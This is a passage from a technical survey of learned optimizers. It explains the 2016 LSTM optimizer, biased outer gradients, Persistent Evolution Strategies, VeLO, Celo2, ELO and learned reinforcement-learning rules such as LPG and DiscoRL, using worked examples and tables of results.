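where $T$ is the horizon and $w_t$ is the weight given to the loss after step $t$. If only the end result matters, the natural choice is $w_T = 1$ and zero for every other step. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead set every weight to 1, for a practical reason. They split each run of 100 steps into stretches of 20 and computed the outer gradient for one stretch at a time. If only step 100 counted, the first four stretches would contain no loss at all, so the outer loop could learn nothing from them.

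Training an optimizer on the sum of the losses at every step, rather than on the final loss, changes the goal somewhat. Suppose one rule cuts the loss to 0.3 at once and then stalls, while another lowers it evenly from 1 to 0 over 100 steps. The losses add up to about 30 for the first rule and 50 for the second, so the first has the lower sum even though it ends with the higher loss. Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, trained a related optimizer on the final loss only (presumably the final loss of each stretch) and got slightly better results. They suggest that such a rule is more flexible because it doesn't need to produce a low loss at every step.

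### One small network for thousands of parameters

A network with 784 input pixels, 20 hidden units and ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits has 15,910 parameters. An LSTM that received the gradients for all of them at once would need an enormous number of weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoid this with a *coordinatewise* design, in which the LSTM handles one parameter at a time, using the same weights $\phi$ for all of them but a separate memory for each. The LSTM has two layers of 20 units regardless of the optimizee's size, so the same trained rule can run on a bigger network.

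The separate memories are expensive. Each LSTM unit stores two numbers, which makes 80 for every parameter of the optimizee, whereas Adam stores two.

The design also prevents the rule from using any relationship between parameters, and two parameters with the same gradient history always get the same update. Andrychowicz and colleagues sketch two extensions in an appendix. One averages some of the memory cells across all parameters. The other adds a shared memory that could in theory let the rule imitate BFGS, a classical method that estimates how moving in one direction changes the gradient in another.

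Gradients in different layers can also differ in size by orders of magnitude, and a neural network tends to respond little to variation among its smallest inputs. In most experiments, the LSTM therefore received the logarithm of each gradient's size, divided by 10, along with the gradient's sign. Gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001 become −0.46 and −0.92, which are much easier to distinguish. A separate formula handles gradients very close to zero, where the logarithm would approach minus infinity.

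### Differentiating through a run

To compute the outer gradient, the software *unrolls* the inner loop, treating 20 steps as one long calculation. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backwards through this calculation, from the losses to $\phi$. A change in $\phi$ affects the losses in three ways:

1. It changes the update $g_t$, which moves $\theta$ at that step and stays in every later value of $\theta$.
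2. It changes the LSTM's memory, which affects later updates.
3. Because $\theta$ has moved, the next gradient is different too, and the LSTM receives that gradient as its input.

Andrychowicz and colleagues leave out the third effect by assuming that $\partial \nabla_t / \partial \phi = 0$. Including it would require the second derivatives of $f$, which measure how the gradient changes with $\theta$.

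A parabola shows what this leaves out. Take the gentler of the two earlier parabolas, $f(x) = x^2/2$, whose gradient is simply $x$, and start at $x_0 = 1$ again. The update rule is plain gradient descent, and its step size $\alpha$ plays the part of $\phi$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first step goes to 0.5 and the second to 0.25. Written out in full, the end point is

$$x_2 = x_0 - \alpha\nabla_0 - \alpha\nabla_1, \qquad \nabla_0 = 1, \quad \nabla_1 = x_1 = 1 - \alpha.$$

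Its true derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{dx_2}{d\alpha} = -\nabla_0 - \nabla_1 - \alpha\frac{d\nabla_1}{d\alpha} = -1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = -1.$$

The slope of the loss at $x_2$ is 0.25, so the true outer gradient is $-0.25$. The shortcut treats $\nabla_1$ as a constant and drops the last term, which gives $-1.5$ for the derivative and $-0.375$ for the outer gradient. It overstates the benefit of increasing $\alpha$ by half because it does not account for a larger first step leaving a smaller gradient for the second.

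Here the error affects only the size of the gradient, but elsewhere it can reverse the sign. The best step size on this parabola is still 1. At $\alpha = 1.2$ the true gradient is $+0.016$, so the outer loop should reduce $\alpha$. The shortcut gives $-0.032$, so the outer loop increases $\alpha$ instead. Repeated outer steps would push $\alpha$ towards 2, where $x$ jumps between 1 and $-1$ forever.

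Scoring both steps removes this problem:

| Step size | Steps scored | True gradient | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | last only | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| 0.5 | both | −0.75 | −0.875 |
| 1.2 | last only | +0.016 | −0.032 |
| 1.2 | both | +0.216 | +0.168 |

When the sum includes both losses, the shortcut has the right sign for every value of $\alpha$. Weighting every step may therefore have made the missing term less harmful, although a two-step example on a parabola is weak evidence about an LSTM.

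The omission seems to have been due to software more than principle. In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), four of whom had worked on the earlier project, attribute it to limitations of Torch, the programming library used there. For their own optimizer, they switched to another library and computed the full gradient.

Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2021), in *Stateless Neural Meta-Learning using Second-Order Gradients*, examined a later LSTM optimizer that relies on the same assumption and learns from a handful of examples. They found no intuition to justify the assumption. When they restored the second derivatives and gave the LSTM raw gradients as input, accuracy rose by 1 to 6 per cent. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the derivatives. They also warned against taking reassurance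 from MAML, a method that learns a network's starting weights and works about as well without second derivatives. MAML's shortcut still moves the starting weights towards weights that suit the task, which is sensible, whereas the LSTM's shortcut leaves out the effect of the LSTM's updates on its later inputs.

The full gradient takes a lot of memory and time to compute, mainly because a standard program stores the intermediate results of every inner step. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of this storage is unnecessary. Its method changes the order of differentiation so that the computer no longer has to keep the intermediate results of each inner gradient calculation, and the answer is still exact. In a representative case, the method used up to 95 per cent less active memory and 25 per cent less time, so there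 is less reason to drop the term now than in 2016.

### Four kinds of optimizee

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared their LSTM with four hand-designed optimizers: plain gradient descent, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's accelerated gradient. They tuned the learning rate of each of these four for each problem and left the other settings at their defaults.

The first family consisted of quadratic functions of ten variables,

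$$f(\theta) = \lVert W\theta - y\rVert^2,$$

with random numbers in the 10 × 10 matrix $W$ and the vector $y$. Every run drew a new function and lasted 100 steps. On freshly drawn test functions, the LSTM reduced the loss much faster than any of the four. This is learning to learn in the strict sense, since the outer loop had never used the test functions.

The second optimizee was the digit network, with 20 hidden units, trained on MNIST in random batches of 128 images. The hidden units were *sigmoid* units, which map any input to a value between 0 and 1. The LSTM again won by a wide margin over 100 steps, and it stayed ahead when the run continued to 200. But the outer loop used a single network and dataset, and only the starting weights and the choice of batches varied between runs, so this result is closer to tuning than the quadratic result is.

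Andrychowicz and colleagues next used a network that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and a fully connected layer of 32 units. One shared LSTM wasn't enough for both types of layer, so they trained one for each. The pair trained the network much faster than the standard methods did. A second pair, trained only on the classes left out of the test, did almost as well.

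The last family was artistic style transfer, where the parameters are the pixels of an image that should combine the content of a photograph with the style of a painting. Meta-training used one style and 1,800 photographs at 64 × 64 pixels. The LSTM beat the standard methods on new photographs. It still did very well with a new style at 128 × 128 pixels, with 49,152 parameters instead of 12,288.

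All these comparisons are by number of inner steps, so they leave out the computation used to train the LSTM and the extra computation each LSTM step takes compared with a step of Adam. The hand-designed methods also had only one setting tuned, while the LSTM had thousands of weights fitted to the problem. The results are good evidence that a learned rule can specialise, but weaker evidence that it would save time.

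### What carried over and what did not

The LSTM trained on the digit network also beat the standard methods at training a network with 40 hidden units and one with two hidden layers. It failed on a network that replaced the sigmoid units with *ReLUs*, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Andrychowicz and colleagues say only that this replacement changes the dynamics of training too much.

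Lv and colleagues reproduced the LSTM and tried it with more types of unit. They compared it with Adam and with their own optimizer, RNNprop, and averaged the loss over 100 runs:

| Optimizer | Sigmoid units (used in meta-training) | Tanh units | ReLU units | ELU units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM from 2016 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 13.51 |
| RNNprop | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Adam | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

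A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a loss of about 2.3. The LSTM therefore left the network with ELU units (a smoothed version of ReLU) far worse than a network that had learned nothing.

The trouble seems to come from the size of the gradients. ReLU units aren't a problem in themselves, because the CIFAR-10 network used them and its LSTMs trained on it successfully. An LSTM trained on only one kind of network can learn a fixed step size that suits it, much as 17/65 suits two parabolas and fails on a steeper one. Lv and colleagues countered this with *random scaling*, which multiplies each parameter of the optimizee by a random factor between about 0.05 and 20 during meta-training. No single step size then works, so the rule has to set the size from the gradients it receives. RNNprop also divides each gradient by its recent typical size, as Adam does. In a test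 on the ReLU network, random scaling helped more than any of their other changes.

### Beyond 100 steps

Training a useful network usually takes thousands of steps. Lv and colleagues ran the 2016 LSTM for 10,000 steps on the same network it had trained on. It stopped reducing the loss after about 400 steps, and the loss then rose sharply. The earlier test had run for only 200 steps. Wichrowska and colleagues also found that the LSTM did poorly over longer runs.

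The outer loop never scored anything beyond step 100, so nothing in meta-training discouraged this. Late in a run, the gradients are smaller and noisier than at the start, and the LSTM's memory may drift to values not seen in training. Small mistakes also build up, because each update determines where the next one starts. RNNprop, which was also trained on 100-step runs, kept reducing the loss for all 10,000 steps. Well-tuned standard methods eventually overtook it, though Adam did so only with a learning rate between 0.004 and 0.01.

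The LSTM's failures seem to have come at least partly from its training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, kept its design but trained it differently. They began with runs of 100 steps and lengthened them to 200, 500, 1,000 and more for as long as this helped. More training at a fixed 100 steps tended to make long runs worse, as if the rule were overfitting to that length. They also trained the LSTM to imitate the updates of Adam, Adagrad and plain gradient descent. Though still trained on only the one sigmoid network, the LSTM now worked for 10,000 steps and beat carefully tuned standard methods on the digit network and on a small convolutional one.

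So the failure came largely from the training, and it hasn't gone away entirely. *Celo2* (2026) reports a learned optimizer that works on runs 25 times as long as those in its meta-training, but *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) finds that meta-training still focuses too much on early steps, because every run restarts from the beginning.

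### Which loop changes what

Yegenoglu and colleagues summarise the 2016 method confusingly, in almost the same words in the preprint and journal versions of their L2L article. They describe an LSTM that produces weight updates for a "task LSTM", then say that the outer loop trains the weights of "the inner loop network", which stay fixed in the inner loop.

The sentence is correct only if "the inner-loop network" means the LSTM that produces the updates, which runs in the inner loop with fixed weights. If it means the network that performs the task, the sentence is backwards, because the inner loop exists to change that network's weights, $\theta$. The task networks in the original experiments weren't LSTMs either. When Lv and colleagues later used the 2016 optimizer to train a small LSTM to predict noisy sine waves, the final loss was 26.43, compared with 0.62 for Adam.

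In the original method, the changes happen as follows:

| Quantity | What changes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizee parameters $\theta$ | the LSTM | every inner step |
| LSTM memory $h$ | the LSTM | every inner step |
| LSTM weights $\phi$ | Adam, in the outer loop | after each stretch of 20 inner steps |
| Adam's learning rate | random search | between complete outer-loop searches |

The third row departs slightly from the usual two-loop scheme, in which hyper-parameters stay fixed for a whole inner run. A run of 100 steps has five stretches of 20 steps, so $\phi$ changes four times before the run ends, and the last stretch starts from a $\theta$ that earlier versions of the rule produced.

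## Learned optimizers for large models

The LSTM optimizer of 2016 trained networks with thousands of parameters for a few hundred steps. A language model has millions or billions of parameters and trains for tens of thousands of steps. Thousands of runs of that size would take too much compute, so meta-training has to use small networks and fairly short runs, and the resulting rule has to work on much larger ones. Even on a small network, though, the outer gradient becomes unreliable as the inner run gets longer.

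### Why long runs spoil the outer gradient

The steeper of the two parabolas from the start, $2x^2$, shows the basic difficulty. After $T$ steps of gradient descent from $x = 1$ with step size $\alpha$, the run is at $(1-4\alpha)^T$, and the outer gradient of its final loss $\ell$ is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\alpha} = -16\,T\,(1-4\alpha)^{2T-1}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the gradient with respect to $\alpha$ is about 96,000 after ten steps and $2 \times 10^{32}$ after a hundred, so an outer loop that followed it would move $\alpha$ very far. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the gradient's size after a hundred steps is about $10^{-41}$, which would leave $\alpha$ effectively unchanged.

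In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) derive the general version, in which the outer gradient contains a product with one factor for every inner step. They also describe a problem that rescaling the gradient wouldn't fix. Their example is the function $w^2(w-3)(w-4)$, which has a shallow valley at 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. An optimizer with momentum starts at $-1.2$. With low momentum it settles in the shallow valley, with more it reaches the deep one, and with still more it swings between them before settling. After many steps, the final loss is almost flat as a function of momentum, except for near-vertical cliffs where the end point switches valleys, so the slope at any one point gives little information about which side of a cliff is better.

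Real networks behave similarly. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed. The runs began almost identically but had drifted far apart by step 40.

### Why short runs favour small steps

Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided backpropagating through whole runs by cutting each run into stretches of 20 steps. But a rule that does well over a short stretch may do poorly over the whole run. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) traced this to a conflict between reducing noise quickly and making slow progress.

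Suppose a loss has a steep direction with curvature 1 and a shallow one with curvature 0.01. Random batches add noise to the gradient in the steep direction, so a large step size keeps the parameters bouncing. A smaller step size reduces the bouncing and immediately lowers the loss, but it also slows progress in the shallow direction, where the benefit of larger steps appears only after many steps.

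Suppose each direction contributes 0.5 to the average loss at the start, and there is enough noise that a step size of 1 keeps the steep direction's contribution at 0.5. Choosing the best step size for the next step alone gives step sizes that keep shrinking, starting with 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26. After 110 steps the loss is about 0.45, nearly all of it in the shallow direction. A schedule that holds the step size at 1 for 100 steps and then reduces it over the last ten ends at a loss of about 0.11. At step 100, just before the reduction, this schedule still has the higher loss, 0.57 against 0.46.

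On a noiseless quadratic loss, choosing the step size and momentum greedily at every step is optimal, a result that Wu and colleagues credit to Martens and Grosse. Wu and colleagues proved that the greedy step size is still optimal with noise but without momentum, if every direction has the same curvature and noise. Neural networks have both noise and very uneven curvature. When the researchers tuned learning rates for networks with a horizon of 100 steps, typical at the time, the outer loop produced values several orders of magnitude too small.

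Joining many stretches together doesn't remove the bias. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate over runs of 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. When they cut the runs into short stretches, the outer loop moved away from that value and the outer loss rose. Stretches of 1,000 steps or more gave better results.

### Persistent Evolution Strategies

The evolution strategies of the chip experiments offer a way around the exploding gradient. The version used for learned optimizers weights each random change by the resulting loss instead of its rank, and so estimates the outer gradient as

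$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i\,L(\phi+\epsilon_i),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the optimizer's weights, $L$ is the loss of an inner run, and the $N$ random perturbations $\epsilon_i$ have standard deviation $\sigma$. In practice, each perturbation comes with its opposite, $-\epsilon_i$, which cancels much of the noise.

Evolution strategies estimate the slope of a blurred outer loss, averaged over settings near $\phi$. Blurring turns cliffs in the loss into gentler slopes that the search can follow. The method also needs no backward pass through the run, so it avoids the long product of derivatives that can explode. In one experiment by Metz and colleagues, the variance of the backpropagation gradient started about five orders of magnitude below that of the evolution-strategy estimate and ended about twenty orders above it.

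The drawback is that each update of $\phi$ requires a complete inner run for every perturbation. Applying the method to short stretches allows more frequent updates but brings back the bias. All the perturbed copies start each stretch from the same inner state, so their losses don't reflect how $\phi$ affected that state.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a simple correction. Each copy keeps its own inner run going from one stretch to the next. It draws a new perturbation for every stretch and keeps a running total $\xi$ of all the perturbations so far. The estimate becomes

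$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t^{(i)}L_t^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_t^{(i)} = \epsilon_1^{(i)}+\dots+\epsilon_t^{(i)},$$

where $L_t^{(i)}$ is the loss of copy $i$ in stretch $t$, and $T$ now counts stretches.

To see why the running total removes the bias, suppose we give each stretch its own copy of $\phi$, with all the copies equal. The true outer gradient is the sum of the effects of changing each copy. The loss in stretch 3 depends on the copies used in stretches 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying that loss by $\epsilon_1$ and averaging gives the effect of the first copy, because the other perturbations are independent of $\epsilon_1$ and average out. The same is true of $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$, so multiplying by the sum of all three gives the total effect. Perturbations from stretch 4 onwards can't affect the loss in stretch 3, so the sum can leave them out. The short-stretch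 version multiplies by $\epsilon_3$ alone, so it misses the effects of the first two copies.

The two-step example from the previous section, on the gentle parabola with $\alpha = 0.5$, shows the difference when each stretch is one step. The loss after the second step has slope $-0.125$ with respect to each step's $\alpha$. With small perturbations and many copies, the short-stretch method arrives at $-0.125$, while Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES) arrives at the true total of $-0.25$.

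PES is unbiased only for the blurred loss, which matches the original exactly only in special cases such as quadratic losses. The proof of unbiasedness also assumes that $\phi$ is fixed, but in practice $\phi$ changes after every stretch, so the inner state comes partly from older versions of the rule. Small outer steps limit this error. Noise can also build up, because $\xi$ is a sum of more and more random draws. When Vicol and colleagues cut the run into more stretches in a text-prediction test, the variance fell at first, then rose in proportion to the number of stretches.

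Even so, PES worked when Vicol and colleagues meta-trained a small learned optimizer on 1,000-step runs cut into stretches of only four steps. It reached lower losses than the short-stretch version and gave more consistent results from different starting weights.

### VeLO and the cost of scale

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google, 2022) used ordinary evolution strategies over complete training runs, so the learned optimizer could be scored directly on the final training loss. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The tasks were to train randomly generated networks of many kinds, including image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers.

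In VeLO, an LSTM with 512 units processes each weight matrix as a whole and generates the weights of a tiny network, with four units in each hidden layer, that computes the update for every parameter. The LSTM therefore runs once per matrix rather than once per parameter. It also receives the current loss and the fraction of the run completed, so VeLO can set its own learning-rate schedule. VeLO's step sizes rose early in a run and shrank towards the end, a pattern that people usually program by hand.

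Without tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks. On about half of them, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a flexible relative of Adam, on more than 85 per cent of the tasks, even though NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials on each.

Metz and colleagues report that VeLO lost its advantage on large models, falling behind tuned standard methods above about 500 million parameters. Among their image models, the clearest case had 650 million. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. Few of the meta-training tasks had models with even 25 million parameters. VeLO also had trouble with long runs. Meta-training had covered runs of up to 200,000 steps, but on one network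 that predicts the properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps and got worse in absolute terms at 200,000 or more.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) later tested VeLO on an independent set of benchmark tasks and found no consistent advantage over hand-designed rules, even within VeLO's range. The number of training steps that the user gives VeLO at the start also needed tuning, which weakens the claim that it has no hyper-parameters.

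Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, rewrote VeLO for PyTorch and tried it on two realistic training runs, along with μLO, a learned optimizer whose meta-training used runs of only 1,000 steps:

| Optimizer | Final loss, language model with 355 million parameters | Accuracy, image model with 86 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 2.89 | 78.4% |
| Adam with a tuned schedule | 2.91 | 77.2% |
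| μLO | 3.18 | 62.1% |

VeLO is slightly ahead in both columns, a respectable result for a rule without tuning but a modest one for 4,000 TPU-months of training. μLO's training diverged after 65,000 steps, which looks like the LSTM optimizer's failure on a larger scale. When Janson and colleagues added a hand-set schedule that gradually lowers the step size, μLO completed all 150,000 steps and reached 71 per cent. VeLO gained little from such a schedule, presumably because it already had its own.

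The comparison is by number of steps, and VeLO's steps take longer than Adam's. For the language model on a single graphics processor, with four sequences per batch, computing the gradient took 590 milliseconds. Adam's update then took 20 milliseconds and VeLO's took 284, so VeLO's whole step was 43 per cent longer. Janson and colleagues had already cut VeLO's update time by 88 per cent with specialised code. The overhead shrinks with larger batches, and sharing the update among four processors reduced it to 13 per cent on a smaller model.

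### Celo2: learning only the direction

*Celo2*, from February 2026, starts from the observation that a hand-set schedule can rescue a learned rule. Its outer loop doesn't try to learn the step size at all. A small network with two hidden layers of eight units computes a raw update $\Delta$ for each parameter. Its inputs include the gradient, the parameter's own value and running averages of past gradients over several time scales. For a whole weight matrix $p$, the simplest version of the update is

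$$p \leftarrow p - \eta\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_{\text{rms}}} - \eta\lambda p.$$

Here $\lVert\Delta\rVert_{\text{rms}}$ is the root mean square of the numbers in $\Delta$. The last term, weight decay, shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The user chooses the step size $\eta$, its schedule and the decay $\lambda$.

Dividing by the root mean square removes the overall size of the network's output. Raw updates of (3, −4) and (0.003, −0.004) both become (0.85, −1.13). The network can still make one parameter move further than another in the same matrix, but it can't make the whole matrix take a larger or smaller step. A learned step size suited only to small image classifiers therefore can't carry over to a language model.

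The full version also uses a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Before normalising, it *orthogonalises* the update for each weight matrix, making it about equally strong in all its independent directions. A $2 \times 2$ update with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere would become roughly the identity matrix, so a dominant direction no longer outweighs a rare but useful one. Biases and similar parameters get ordinary Adam updates.

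Meta-training used four image collections, including handwritten digits and house numbers, with every image shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The networks were small, and the runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps. PES updated the rule every 50 steps. The whole process took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months come to nearly 3 million chip-hours, about 650,000 times as much chip time, although the chips aren't directly comparable.

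Several details of this recipe matter a good deal. The simpler version, without orthogonalisation, gave the following losses on a language model with 30 million parameters:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.81 |
| Raw output, no normalisation | 3.96 |
| Normalisation added only after meta-training | 3.99 |
| Four units per hidden layer instead of eight | 4.13 |
| No random rescaling of the tasks | 4.42 |

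The last row shows what Lv and colleagues called random scaling, here using one factor between 0.001 and 1,000 for all of a network's parameters. It still helps more than anything else in the table. Normalisation helps only if it is present during meta-training, which suggests that the learned optimizer learns a different rule when it can't rely on size.

Celo2 then trained language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest is about a million times the size of the meta-training networks. Training stayed stable, and Celo2 was ahead of both tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and VeLO in the reported loss curves. It also roughly matched AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO's scores stopped improving early. The simpler version takes no longer per step than Adam. Orthogonalisation makes each step of the full version take about 1.3 times as long.

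Celo2 gains this generality but needs the tuning that VeLO was meant to abolish. The search covered seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. The best learning rate was 0.000464 for the smallest language model, 0.0002 for the middle one and 0.00002 for the largest, a fall by a factor of 23. The outer loop now sets less than it did in 2016, when the LSTM's weights determined the direction and size of every update. VeLO's weights also determined the schedule. With Celo2, a person sets the size and the schedule by running trial trainings, as with Adam.

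### ELO: practising the later part of a run

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published ELO ("efficient long-horizon" learning). The procedure shifts meta-training towards late steps, which are seldom reached by runs that start from scratch.

Its main part is a *resume buffer*. At the end of each inner run, the program saves the run's state from the step with the lowest loss. After that step the loss levelled off or began to rise, so this is where the rule needs training. The next run resumes from the saved state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh, so a chain of runs contains about five on average. Single runs last at most 2,000 steps, but when Huang and colleagues set the probability to 0.9, some chains reached step 91,221. The saved state includes the running totals that PES needs, so resuming adds no truncation bias.

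Used alone, the buffer made meta-training unstable. An untrained rule makes large errors, and a long chain of runs compounds them. Huang and colleagues therefore added an expert, meaning an existing hand-designed optimizer. At every inner step, both the expert and the learned rule propose new parameters, and the run moves to a weighted average of the two:

$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-w)\,\theta^{\text{expert}}_{n+1} + w\,\theta^{\text{learned}}_{n+1}.$$

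The weight $w$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ELO's meta-training. At the start the expert alone determines the updates, so the loss of the run does not depend on the learned rule. The outer loop therefore begins by scoring how closely the rule's proposal matches the expert's, and shifts to the ordinary loss as $w$ rises. Direction counts for 70 per cent of the match and size for 30 per cent. By the end, the expert has no influence and the rule can improve on it. Chen and colleagues had also used imitation, but alternated it with ordinary training.

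Meta-training Celo2's design with ELO, using Muon as the expert, took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100 processor. The meta-training tasks were again the four sets of 8 × 8 images. The resulting rule beat AdamW, Muon and the original Celo2 on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. A standard image model reached 76.4 per cent accuracy with the new rule, compared with 75.9 with Celo2 and 74.0 with AdamW. On a different image model, ResNet-50, its lead over AdamW was only 0.3 points. At 1.3 billion parameters, ELO still improved on Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss.

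The two wins over Muon are weaker evidence than they look. Huang and colleagues chose Muon as the expert by comparing results on the 30-million-parameter model, and chose the resume probability of 0.8 by comparing three values on the 124-million-parameter model. A separate image task would have favoured a probability of 0.1. People therefore used both language models to tune the optimizer by hand, in a loop of their own, so neither model is a clean meta-test. With so few options to choose from, the effect is probably small. But Muon won on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which played no part in choosing these settings.

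### How much does the learned part contribute?

Meta-training with little compute clearly generalises in one sense. A rule meta-trained only on tiny images can train a language model a million times larger without diverging, which VeLO couldn't do despite using vastly more compute. It's less clear how much of this is due to the outer loop, because normalisation, orthogonalisation, Adam for some of the parameters and a hand-set schedule would all make a mediocre rule work better.

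One comparison in *Celo2* nearly isolates the effect of the learned part. On the 124-million-parameter model, one version of Celo2 multiplies its normalised updates by 0.2, as the tested version of Muon does. The two then differ only in what they orthogonalise. Muon uses a running average of the gradients, while Celo2 uses the output of its learned network. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were practically tied, at 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon. This suggests that 4.5 hours of meta-training found a rule about as good as a well-chosen average. That is impressive because the meta-training never used a language model, but it gives practitioners little reason to switch from Muon.

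ELO's results suggest that better meta-training can get more out of the same small network, at least on small language models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules carry over between model sizes less well than strong hand-designed optimizers do. They expect larger-scale meta-training to help but lacked the resources to try it. VeLO is the only real test of that idea so far. But VeLO also had to learn step sizes and schedules, so its failure doesn't show whether larger-scale meta-training would help a rule like Celo2's.

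The compute needed for meta-training has fallen further since then. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) reports a learned optimizer that took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train on classification runs of 160 steps. Without retraining, it updated a model's 85.1 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the largest meta-training network had. It also trained an image model to higher accuracy than Adam did. AdamW was the best of the tuned hand-designed methods in that test, but finding its settings took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours, 8.6 times as long as meta-training the learned optimizer. On a billion-parameter model, even one extra tuning run would take far more compute than the meta-training did, so a learned optimizer that worked at the first attempt would save much more compute. But 85 million parameters is well below the size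 at which VeLO began to fall behind.

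## Reinforcement learning agents and the search for their learning rule

The learned optimizers described so far all start from a loss written by a person and determine only how the parameters respond to its gradient. In reinforcement learning, choosing the loss is part of the problem. A game gives an agent rewards but no correct answers, so researchers have to invent training targets. The temporal-difference rule on the Heidelberg chip used a slightly later estimate of future reward as its target.

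An outer loop can search for the targets instead. The optimizee is then an agent's whole *lifetime* in one game, from random weights to trained player, and the fitness is the agent's *return*, the total reward it earns. The task family is a set of games. (Some other agents adapt to new tasks through memory alone, with fixed weights. Here the agent's weights change, as in ordinary training.)

### Learned Policy Gradient

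Most earlier searches for reinforcement learning rules had kept the *value function*, a hand-designed prediction of future reward, and learned only how to use it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) removed it. The agent has a policy $\pi$, which gives each action a probability, and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. The learning rule is an LSTM called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). It processes 20 steps of play from last to first, so its output for each step can depend on what happened afterwards.

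For each step, LPG receives the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and $y$ for the current and next states. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\right].$$

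The first term makes the chosen action $a$ more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves $y$ towards its target. Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\alpha_y$ sets the strength of the change. LPG never receives the screen or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train agents in games with different observations and controls.

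The vector $y$ matters because episodes can last up to 2,000 steps. A reward 500 steps after an action never appears in the same 20-step stretch as the action. The rule can connect them only if the agent's predictions at the end of a stretch carry information about later rewards. Training earlier predictions on later ones is called *bootstrapping*, and LPG learned to do this although nothing in the design required it. From $y$ alone, a small network could recover ordinary value estimates, including estimates for shorter time scales than the one LPG was using. Oh and colleagues also tried a version with a conventional value function built in, which was easier to meta-train but ended up much worse.

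Meta-training used 15 toy environments, which were either grid worlds with objects to collect or chains of states in which the first action determines a reward at the end. The outer loop ran 960 lifetimes in parallel and computed the outer gradient through five agent updates at a time. Meta-training took about 24 hours on a 16-core TPU. On most of the toy environments, LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm that the outer loop itself used to estimate the outer gradient.

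Without further meta-training, LPG then trained agents on 57 Atari games and exceeded human scores on 14, but it performed worse than A2C overall. Oh and colleagues had used two of the games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the rule and its settings, so the other 55 are a cleaner test. The researchers also had to set the agent's learning rate by hand for Atari, as they would for any other algorithm.

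### One inner update in DiscoRL

Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced the toy environments with full video games. Its method, DiscoRL, gives the agent more to predict. Besides a policy and a vector $y$ for each situation, the agent outputs a second free vector, $z$, for each possible action. According to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the agent also makes two predictions with fixed meanings, one about the value of each action and one about its own policy.

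An inner update has three steps:

1. The agent plays, and the program stores a short stretch of actions, rewards, episode endings and agent outputs.
2. The rule network, again an LSTM running backwards through time, turns the stretch into targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$.
3. The agent's weights take a gradient step that brings its outputs closer to the targets.

In simplified form, the agent's loss is

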